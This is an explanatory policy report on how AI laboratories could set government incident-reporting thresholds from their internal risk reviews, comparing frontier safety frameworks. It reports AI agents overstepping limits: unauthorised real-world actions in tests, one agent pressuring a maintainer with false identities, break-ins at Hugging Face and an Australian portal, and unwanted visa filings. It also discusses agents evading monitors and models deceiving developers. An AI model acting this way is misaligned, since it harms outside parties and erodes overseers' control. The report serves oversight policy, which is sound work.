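# Incident-reporting thresholds tied to AI laboratories' internal risk reviews

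## What a reporting threshold is and how a risk review can set one

A reporting threshold is the rule that determines which events an AI company must report to a government. It matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because their staff see a lot of odd model behaviour, most of which has no serious consequences. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave a cybersecurity exercise to AI agents, which are models with tools that let them act on their own. The agents had live internet access, and the testers had switched off some safeguards. The institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, according to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities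 to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. If a private laboratory had run the same exercise, it would have had to decide whether to report all ten runs to a government, only the malicious code, or nothing.

The question became urgent that same month, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that by October four laboratories had disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or testing. The article is by an executive at a security vendor, whose own tally is above 80.

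Reporting everything is impractical. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that automated monitors already produce so many alerts that people must sort them by hand. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) adds that very broad definitions bury the serious reports under trivial ones, while vague definitions leave each company to decide for itself what to report. The Forum would leave most near-misses to voluntary sharing. Its members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, would have to file the reports and so have an interest in narrow rules, but its point about volume holds regardless.

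### Incidents, near-misses and control incidents

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit that someone set for it. A near-miss stops short of that but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Wei and Heim count near-misses as a kind of incident. In their account, a flaw in a system is a hazard, and when that hazard meets the outside world, it leads to an event that either could have done harm or did. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues still found disagreement. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that writes common policy standards, ties the word to harm that has happened, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes cases of near harm.

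In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices, preceded by definitions for incidents in which an AI agent misbehaves on its own. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's means of oversight. (The document's full term is "SI control incident", since the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".) "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An event can qualify without harming anyone outside the company.

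US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that jeopardises information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that violates security law or policy. The agencies say that the AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An agent that breaks into another company's servers causes both, but one that makes unauthorised payments may cause only a control incident. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a real case in which Anthropic told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department said that its own systems were never compromised.

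The older vocabulary fits such a case badly because it assumes an intruder, and this case had none. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST that existing federal definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

Under the new definition, if an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident. The TechRadar article calls this a blind spot, and it probably is one for an affected company, though many such attacks would still count as cybersecurity incidents. The terminology is still changing, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may split its general guidance in two, with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve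 AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

None of these definitions settles what to report, because "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable" both call for judgement. The agencies leave a common severity score to future work and, for now, advise each company to write its own criteria and scoring. A company's internal risk review is the natural source for these, since it already records the risks that worried the company and its reasons for going ahead.

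### The internal risk review

An internal risk review is the process by which a laboratory assesses a model's risks and decides whether its safeguards suffice. Practice varies, but in outline, staff first identify threats, meaning ways the model could do serious damage, and test whether it could carry them out. They then judge whether the safeguards would stop it. Someone with authority approves or refuses the next step, which may be a training run, use inside the company or a public release. Finally, the laboratory records the reasons for the decision. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, names risk assessment and risk mitigation among the four pillars of frontier AI governance, so this outline is not specific to one company.

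*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed guide to writing such a document. It concerns models that a company uses internally, often for weeks or months before any release. For the threat that a model misbehaves on its own initiative, a laboratory following the guide provides evidence about the model's means, motive and opportunity. Means are what the model is able to do, as measured by capability tests. Motive is its tendency to misbehave, which the laboratory can assess using logs of misbehaviour that staff have already seen and "honeypot" tests, which offer the model a tempting chance to break the rules. Opportunity depends on the permissions the model holds and the monitoring around it. Because harm requires all three, a laboratory may approve a very capable model with a doubtful record if it believes that restricted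 permissions and monitoring leave the model no opportunity to cause harm.

That approval then depends on particular claims, for instance that agents cannot reach the internet from the test machines, or that a monitor would catch an attempt. In other safety-critical industries, engineers call a structured argument of this sort a safety case. It consists of a main claim, narrower claims that support it, and evidence for those narrower claims. Under the October practices, as summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a company should likewise carry out a structured risk assessment before training runs, evaluations or deployments, and start only when its leadership is satisfied with the risk. After an incident, it should record what remaining risk it accepted when it resumed.

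For incident reporting, a risk review's written reasons matter more than its verdict. Almost no later event would plainly contradict a bare verdict that a model is "safe to deploy", but staff can compare an event with the reasons for that verdict.

### Four kinds of trigger

A duty to report can depend on harm done, a listed type of event, a capability reached, or a departure from the laboratory's own risk review.

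One kind of threshold requires a report when harm occurs. For example, if an AI agent managing a hospital's operating schedule cancels an urgent operation and the patient dies, the company behind the agent must report the death. The EU AI Act mainly uses this kind of threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death, serious damage to health or another grave harm on a short list. An advantage of this approach is that officials can usually check whether harm has occurred, but the report comes after the damage.

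Drafters can extend a harm trigger to cover harm that might have happened. The OECD's "serious AI hazard", for example, is an event that could plausibly lead to death or comparable damage. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, objects that staff on call cannot apply such a test. If they learn that someone will use their system to amplify a flood of internet traffic against a water treatment plant, and no expert in water infrastructure is on shift, they may not know whether a disaster "could plausibly" follow.

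A threshold can also be a list of events, which requires less judgment from companies. Suppose a rule covers any copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on a machine outside the company's control. If a misconfigured backup script puts a copy on a contractor's server for an hour, the company must report it even if nobody opens it. California's SB 53 combines a list with a test of harm. Three of its four events count only if harm results. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Any list is limited to the events its drafters thought of, and few drafters would have thought of an agent filing visa applications.

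A capability trigger requires a report when a model reaches a set level of ability, even if no incident has occurred. Suppose that in tests before release, a new model coaches untrained volunteers through a step in making a toxin at which every earlier model failed. If the company had promised to notify a government when a model reached that level, it would now have to do so. Laboratories have made such promises. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy at the time, under which the company would notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the ASL-2 standard, then its baseline safeguards. A capability trigger gives a government early notice of what a model can do, but it doesn't cover what the model later does.

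A review-based threshold depends on what the laboratory concluded in its risk review. Suppose a laboratory approves a week of agent training because its review found that the agents cannot reach the internet. On the third day, a log shows that one agent fetched a public weather page. The page did no harm, no list of reportable incidents mentions weather pages, and the model is no more capable than before. The event is still reportable because it shows that a reason for the approval was false.

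Ortega, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, comes closest to this in print. Ortega proposes that a company write a "national security case" before it releases a frontier model, arguing that the model poses no unacceptable threat. An incident would then be "any event which weakens a claim" in that case, and the company would have 24 hours from discovery to tell a government agency. In Ortega's example, a company has claimed that its model could not meaningfully help a technically trained person without cyber expertise to attack critical infrastructure, and then finds someone using the model as a coach for an attack on an electricity substation. Engineers of self-driving vehicles already do something similar. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes how the safety standard UL 4600 requires indicators that detect possible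 violations of the claims in a vehicle's safety case.

The approach is attractive because a company does much of the sorting in advance, in calm conditions, and near-misses get reported without anyone having to guess at plausible disasters. However, Ortega's scheme covers only publicly released models, although the same method could in principle extend to internal use. It also sets no standard for how much evidence "weakens" a claim. The weather page is an easy case, but a repeat test on which the model scores slightly higher than before is harder to judge.

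### From occurrence to notification

Any deadline needs a starting point, and four moments are easy to confuse. Occurrence is when the event happens. Detection is when someone notices signs of it. Determination is when the company formally decides that the event meets the threshold. Notification is when the company tells the government, or whoever else has a right to know.

An episode in Philadelphia shows why the delay before detection and the delay between detection and reporting need separate names. On July 18, 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the city's police. The company did not notice for 72 days, and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months in detection and reporting. Nearly all of that delay came before detection, so a strict deadline running from detection would hardly have shortened it. The TechRadar article says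 that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, but that total alone does not show whether the company noticed late or noticed early and deliberated.

Better monitoring would help with detection, but only to a limited extent. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

The company controls when it makes a determination, so if the clock starts then, it can put off the deadline by continuing to investigate. If the clock starts at detection, the first report will go out before anyone understands the event. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished analysis of causes will produce unreliable reports. That is fair, but it is a stronger argument for requiring less in the first report than for delaying it. Ortega's form would require only a brief account of what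 happened, the effects, and the steps taken so far. Ortega also expects a written case to make determination faster, but concedes that some events will remain hard to classify.

### The laboratory as witness and interested party

Detection and determination usually happen inside the company, which is the central difficulty for any threshold. The laboratory knows its systems best. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper led by Noam Kolt and posted by the think tank IAPS, starts from the premise that developers have access to safety information that governments would need to regulate well. Outsiders may not even know that a model exists. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026.

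The same company has reasons to keep quiet. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and Hoefer observes that it would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that voluntary information sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. Laboratories sometimes come forward anyway, as Anthropic did when it told the government about the visa applications. But Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries and found that reporting systems rarely both teach lessons and hold companies to account, because the prospect of a fine discourages the candour needed to learn from incidents.

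A review-based threshold only partly solves this problem. The laboratory commits itself before it knows which event will prove embarrassing, which makes it harder to interpret the threshold in its own favour afterwards. But the laboratory also writes the review, and so helps set the threshold. Ortega admits that the proposal rewards companies for making as few claims as possible, and suggests that the government agency check each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A claim that broad would cover almost any serious cyber event, but the staff on call would again have to judge whether an event is bad enough to count, which Ortega wanted to spare them.

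## What the laboratories' safety frameworks review, and when they tell a government

Most large laboratories describe their internal risk review in a frontier safety framework, a public document that explains how the company will limit the dangers of its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Twelve developers had a framework by the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison that predates the 2026 revisions.

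The frameworks developed around capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. They cover tests and approvals at length but contain very little about incidents. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets itself a deadline for reporting incidents to a government, and outside reviewers found no incident-reporting scheme at Google DeepMind. A few clauses, however, come close to a reporting threshold based on a company's internal review.

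### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and any internal model whose risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports. A new release does not by itself require a Risk Report. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an analysis of a single model when it releases one significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also does so within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research.

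A Risk Report sets out the threats Anthropic considered, the evidence about its models' capabilities and tendencies, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. A review-based threshold needs these written reasons, and few companies publish them so fully.

Anthropic's own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who help govern the company, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk its competitors already create. Outside review is compulsory only when a model crosses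 the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important information, although the trust can request a review at any time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI welcomed the reports for their transparency but pointed out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

No clause reopens the review simply because an incident has occurred. If an incident persuaded staff that an internal model was much riskier than they had believed, the 30-day clock would start. Otherwise, Anthropic promises only to keep its safeguards as the last Risk Report described them, or to track noteworthy deviations and report them, generally in the next Risk Report.

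This is a kind of review-based rule, because the earlier document determines what counts as a deviation. But it covers the company's practices, and a model can misbehave while those practices stay the same. Anthropic has deviated from its description if engineers switch off a monitor for a week, but arguably not if the monitor runs as described and an agent gets past it, even though the second event reflects worse on the safeguard. The next report also goes to the public, who may wait up to six months for it.

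Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. If the company substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, and it "may" tell the public. The policy contains no equivalent step for telling a government.

Version 3.4 no longer includes Anthropic's pledge to tell the US government when a model needs stronger protections than ASL-2. The Future of Life Institute still recorded that pledge in November 2025. Dropping it probably matters little in practice, because Anthropic already applies the stronger ASL-3 protections and officials would have learned little from a notice about leaving ASL-2. But no commitment with a deadline has replaced it. The nearest substitute is a plan to identify the most worrying routes to novel chemical and biological weapons and give policymakers advice on detecting them.

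In December 2025 Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to address its legal duties under California's SB 53. The framework covers cyber offence and the response to safety incidents. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and has no threshold for cyber capabilities. In a June proposal to governments, Anthropic (2026) listed a general duty to disclose incidents "on an ongoing basis" among the obligations it wants for frontier developers, though the Responsible Scaling Policy does not promise such disclosure.

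### OpenAI's two frameworks and the changes since August 2026

OpenAI has two frameworks with different purposes. The voluntary one, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is now in its second version. It tracks three areas of capability, including biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity, and sets High and Critical thresholds. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. Leadership can override the group, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) want OpenAI to remove that power. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

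OpenAI changed much of its practice after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the text of its framework has lagged behind. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI said it needed an approach that extended beyond the current framework and that it "will evolve" the document. Six weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said it was still working on a framework to codify the new practices. It does not appear to have published a third version of the framework since.

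OpenAI now believes that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, but doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November a model needed one safety review before it moved from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Reviews therefore now begin well before release, in the period where the July incident revealed a gap.

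It is less clear who does this work. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

OpenAI also introduced an internal incident threshold in August. Automated monitors watch training runs and evaluations in which capable models use tools. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are paged. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This procedure has a clear trigger, a short deadline and a default for cases of doubt, all of which a government reporting rule would also need, but it doesn't require OpenAI to notify anyone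 outside the company.

The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, is meant to satisfy regulators. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and said the newer document applies its relevant parts to specific legal duties, mainly California's and the EU's. Under this framework, when OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it writes down why, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A company that does this properly has listed in advance the foreseeable events that would undermine its approval.

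OpenAI says it will update a model's Model Report, which records the risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the model's risks. It gives a serious incident as one example. An incident can therefore reopen the review, which goes further than Anthropic's policy. But the commitment applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act, and OpenAI will make the update "as appropriate" after a new risk assessment, with no set deadline.

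The Frontier Governance Framework is also limited in scope. It covers models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they circumvent oversight. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July breach mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. It is at best uncertain whether the duty to update a Model Report would have applied to that model. When OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, it nevertheless said that it would take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee under the Preparedness Framework. That was sensible, but both bodies belong to OpenAI or its parent foundation.

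The Frontier Governance Framework relies on the law for reports to governments. Under OpenAI's internal response plan, staff triage possible incidents, grade their severity and investigate them. They then analyse whether any law requires a report or a voluntary commitment makes one advisable, and file by any legal deadline. According to METR's summary, California's deadlines are 15 days in general and 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI has set itself no time limit where no such law applies.

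In October 2026 OpenAI made a looser promise. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, promised to alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore immediately, but only once OpenAI is confident that an incident has occurred. He gave no timeline and said that governments should set their own.

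An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June, and OpenAI told the government on September 10 by emailing a public mailbox. Lehane said that the company had identified the breach in August, during a retrospective search through 50 petabytes of data. So most of the 84-day delay probably came before detection, but between ten and forty days came after it. Lehane accepted that OpenAI should have been "a lot faster". In the company's defence, he made the fair point that some governments want a deep analysis first and others want to know at once, though a fixed deadline would settle when to report.

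### Google DeepMind and the others

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses capability thresholds called "Critical Capability Levels". Its third version adds coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. The index's reviewers could not tell which body inside the company can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

In version 3.0 of its framework, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, Google promises to "aim to share relevant information" with appropriate government authorities if it assesses that a model has reached a critical level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The promise applies where sharing would help the safety of frontier AI.

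That sentence applies only if the model reaches the level, Google concludes that its own safeguards leave a material risk to the public, and Google judges that telling the authorities would help. A company that finds its safeguards inadequate will presumably try to fix them first, and once it has, the risk is no longer unmitigated. The sentence sets no deadline, and "aim" is a weak commitment. An incident matters under this clause only if it changes Google's assessment of the model.

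The institute found no comparable promise from Meta or xAI in November 2025. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has no published safety framework, but it told the institute in a survey that it had a duty roster staffed around the clock, a named incident commander, and a "24-hour communication protocol" with contacts at government agencies for particular kinds of risk. The phrase could mean that Z.ai would send a message within 24 hours or that someone is always available to answer, and the claim is self-reported. Even so, it suggests that a company can prepare to notify a government about an incident without first publishing a safety framework.

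The table sets the frameworks beside a review-based rule, for which it uses Ortega's proposal for national security cases.

| Rule | Trigger | Decider | Recipient | Deadline | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | The calendar, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The public, with redactions; the board and the trust | Every 3–6 months; 30 days for a riskier internal model; none for incidents | Voluntary |
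| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2, with later practice | Test results, or a move to the next stage of use | Leadership, with the Safety Advisory Group reviewing | Internal bodies; the public when OpenAI chooses | None for governments | Voluntary |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | An event that meets a legal definition | OpenAI staff | The authority that the law names | Whatever the law sets | The underlying laws bind; the framework describes compliance |
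| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute | A critical capability level with unmitigated, material risk to public safety | Google DeepMind; the responsible body is unclear | "Appropriate" government authorities | None | Voluntary, and phrased as an aim |
| Review-based rule (Ortega's proposal) | Any event that weakens a claim in the company's case | The company, judging against its own written claims | A government agency | 24 hours from discovery | None yet; a law would have to impose it |

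### Why a capability threshold is not an incident threshold

The capability thresholds in the first column of triggers classify models rather than events, so the laboratories cannot turn them into incident-reporting thresholds just by adding a government to the list of recipients.

OpenAI says that it classifies a model before release by first running automated tests that serve as proxies for the dangerous ability, with score levels set in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached the threshold. Because a high score does not prove that it has, staff then look at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out the ability and tests by outside organisations. They make the final decision by judging all the evidence together, without considering whether the model has harmed anyone.

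The tests also measure only a model's capabilities, not the motive and opportunity that contribute to an incident. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this, since its threshold for misaligned systems includes how heavily people rely on a system and how much sensitive access it has. Most capability thresholds include nothing similar.

Suppose a company trains a large general-purpose model that falls below all four of Anthropic's thresholds. The model gives a chemistry graduate no significant help in making a weapon, and it can't replace one of the few specialists able to design a new one. No one relies on it for sensitive work, and it can't do the job of the company's researchers. An online clinic then uses the model to answer patients' questions about their prescriptions. The model misreads a label and tells a patient to take a weekly drug every day, and the patient dies.

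If the model falls under the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, its developer may now have to report a serious incident, because the EU's list of serious incidents includes deaths. But if the company reran all its tests, the scores could be the same as before.

The example also shows that a threshold tied to a review can cover only the risks the review covers. The frameworks concern catastrophe. OpenAI's governance framework, for instance, describes severe harm partly in terms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A review written to that standard would probably make no claim about prescriptions, so the patient's death would not contradict it. That gap is a good reason to keep a separate threshold based on harm alone.

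Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that Anthropic also found that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold that their hacking skill could have crossed. OpenAI does have one, but it described the Hugging Face breach and the finding that its forthcoming model Astra might be at the Critical level as separate developments. The breach came in July 2026, mainly from the internal research model, which had prompted no such finding. The finding about Astra came from tests in August and did not depend on the model having damaged anything.

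OpenAI applies safeguards when it is in doubt, but waits until it is confident before telling a foreign government about a break-in. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra. It therefore applied its strictest safeguards, because it generally treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show otherwise. With the 30-minute alarm, too, an unresolved doubt stops the run.

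The timing differed just as much. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of August 6 and published it the next day. It also identified the Australian breach in August, but didn't send an email until September 10. Some of this difference is understandable, because a company knows which model it is testing, whereas OpenAI had to find the Australian breach in an enormous quantity of logs, and wrongly accusing its own agent could have alarmed a government needlessly. But once OpenAI had identified the breach, the search was over, and it could have sent a short first notice saying that the details were still uncertain.

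Another reason not to tie a reporting duty to capability thresholds is that the companies keep changing them. In February 2026, explaining why Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Later that month it replaced the policy containing that threshold. It clarified the new threshold for automated research in April, revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, and revised the automated research threshold again in July after finding it difficult to put into measurable terms.

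Anthropic logged these changes publicly, and I see no sign of bad faith in them. Some clearly improved the text. But if a duty to notify depended on such a threshold, the company would be rewriting its own legal obligation every few months. The claims in a risk review also change, but a rule based on the review can use the version in force when the event occurred.

### How the Future of Life Institute graded the companies

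The most systematic outside check on these promises comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on dangerous technology. Its index has an indicator called "Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications". In November 2025, the institute entered "No information found" under serious incident reporting frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For the Chinese companies, it cited national rules instead, such as a 2023 measure that requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content and misuse to the authorities.

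At least some of the companies had plans for handling incidents, but none had said publicly which incidents they would report to a government. OpenAI told the institute in the same round that it had incident protocols with escalation thresholds and staff on call, and that it had used its ability to withdraw a model when an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively. Four of the companies had also signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, though the institute could find little about how they used it.

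The current edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies. A panel of seven experts graded them in six domains, and incident reporting is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. In that domain, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI each received a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D−.

These grades are a weak measure of incident reporting. The same domain includes whether a company publishes its system prompts, signed certain voluntary commitments and answered the institute's survey, so a company could score well without any reporting scheme. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, six days after OpenAI published its governance framework and more than a month before the Hugging Face breach. The B− therefore does not reflect how OpenAI treated Hugging Face or Australia.

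The panel's written advice is more useful than the letters. It urges OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and enforceable from outside, and to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. OpenAI should accept this advice. As the institute words it, the commitment would cover a finding like the one about Astra, but it would not have got the news to Australia any sooner.

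## How to derive a reporting threshold from a risk review

A laboratory that records why it approved a model has most of what it needs to set a reporting threshold. Before anyone uses the model, the laboratory must also decide which events would show that those reasons were wrong and whom it would then tell. No law or published proposal sets out the whole procedure. Ortega's national security case covers the first steps, and a 2026 framework for international incidents offers ways to grade events. Combining parts of both with simple statistics gives a workable method, which the example of an invented company can illustrate.

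### From claims to a written rule

Suppose the company wants to let an AI agent write and test software on its internal machines. The company's leaders approve the plan because staff who reviewed the risks concluded that the agent would act outside its own project in at most 1 of every 10,000 runs, that a monitor would catch at least nine in ten such violations, and that the agent could not log in to the systems that hold customers' data.

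The first step is to list the claims that the approval depended on. A long review contains hundreds of statements, most of them irrelevant to reporting. To find the relevant ones, staff can ask of each statement whether the leaders would still have approved the plan if they had known the statement was false. A wrong date for a training run would not have changed their decision, but they might well have refused if they had known that the monitor caught only half of the violations.

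Reviewers also rely on claims that they never write down, most often that they have considered every way harm could occur. Ortega proposes that the national security case include a claim that its "risk models", the ways reviewers think harm could occur, are comprehensive. If a novice then uses the system to design and spread malware, the event weakens that claim even if the reviewers never mentioned malware. Nearly any surprise shows that a list is incomplete, so a company should limit this claim to surprises that could have changed the approval.

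Next, for each claim, the company names an observable sign that the claim is false. This is easy for the claim about customers' data, because a successful login would appear in the logs. It is harder when the company wouldn't see the harm. If a company wrongly believes its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, it will probably never see the weapon. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that developers are often the only people who can see a model giving dangerous advice, while the people who could assess the damage don't know about the conversation.

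The sign therefore has to be something the company can see. It might be a conversation in which the company's own biologists judge that the model gave a customer working instructions. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest testing a proposed threshold on real cases to see whether staff could apply it under time pressure, and defining measurable proxies in advance where they could not.

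Some claims in a risk review could be false without leaving any observable sign. For example, if a company claims that its model has no hidden goals, the logs may contain nothing that would disprove it. The company should mark such claims as unobservable, so that officials do not treat an absence of reports as evidence that the claims are true.

The company then decides how many events, or how serious an event, will trigger a report. One event is enough if the claim is absolute, but a claim about a rate may be consistent with a single event, so the company needs a count. If events vary in seriousness, it needs a severity scale, which the October federal practices also advise companies to write in advance. Staff rarely know at the start how serious an event will be. For harm that may be irreversible, Gomez and colleagues recommend starting from the worst outcome consistent with the evidence,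 because an early low score can permanently rule out some responses.

The next step is to set the deadline, the recipient and the person who decides. Ortega's limit of 24 hours from discovery is a compromise, because staff need time to consult experts and reread the case, but officials may need to act quickly. Ortega also wants named contacts at the company and the agency, and a telephone line or mailbox that someone monitors around the clock. A monitored channel would have been a better place to send OpenAI's notice about the Australian breach than a public mailbox.

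One person at the company should have the authority to decide whether to report, with a deputy for nights and holidays. The rule also needs a default in case that person cannot decide. In OpenAI's 30-minute alarm procedure, the default is to pause the activity. A company could similarly promise to send a short notice if nobody has decided by, say, the twentieth hour.

The company files the rule with the receiving agency before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses the model. The agency then has a dated copy and can object to a weak rule before use begins.

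Finally, the company revises the rule whenever the review changes. If engineers give the agent access to customers' data, the old claim and its trigger are obsolete. An event should still fall under the version of the rule in force when it happened. The company should send the agency each new version with the reasons for it. Otherwise, it could respond to repeated violations by quietly raising the permitted rate.

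The core of the invented company's rule might look like this:

| Claim in the review | Sign that it is false | When to report |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts outside its project in at most 1 of 10,000 runs | Logs show actions outside the project | At a set count |
| The monitor catches at least nine in ten violations | The monitor misses harmless violations that staff plant as a test | At 10 or more misses out of 50 |
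| The agent cannot log in to systems with customers' data | A successful login | At the first event |

The figure for the monitor allows for some chance variation. A monitor that really catches 90% of violations would miss ten or more out of 50 only about 2% of the time.

### Three designs and how they fail

Review-based thresholds have no standard classification, but they can be sorted by what makes an event reportable. A contradiction rule covers events that conflict with a claim in the company's risk review. A severity rule covers events that score above a level the company set beforehand. A response rule covers events that lead the company to reopen the review, pause the model or add safeguards.

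Suppose the invented company's agent finds an employee's password in a shared file and uses it to log in to a test server. It reads nothing important and breaks nothing, and staff change the password by lunchtime.

Under a contradiction rule, the company must report this incident if its reviewers had claimed that the agent could not obtain passwords. The rule's main strength is that nobody has to estimate what might have happened on a more important server. It typically fails when the reviewers' claims are vague. If they had written only that "access is appropriately controlled", the company could argue that this is still true.

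Under a severity rule, staff would probably give the event a low score and not report it. However, the rule can cover events that nobody made a claim about, such as the death of the patient who misread her prescription on a model's advice. If companies share a scale, officials can also compare their reports. But the people who score an event know where the cut-off is. If they are slightly optimistic about whether the damage will last, they can score it a 3 instead of a 4, and the company will readily believe the lower score.

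A response rule depends on what the company did, which is better documented than what it thought. A company that stopped a training run for two days because of an event can't easily claim that the event was trivial. The rule also covers events that the reviewers didn't foresee or know how to score. In the password case, the company would have to report if it had suspended the agent, but perhaps not if it had only changed the password.

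Staff who know that a pause must be reported to the government may leave the agent running while they investigate. This is worse than the vague claims and shaded scores that the other two designs can produce, because it leaves a possibly dangerous model in operation as well as keeping the government uninformed. A response rule should therefore exempt short precautionary pauses, perhaps those of less than a day, and apply to longer ones and to formal decisions to reopen the review.

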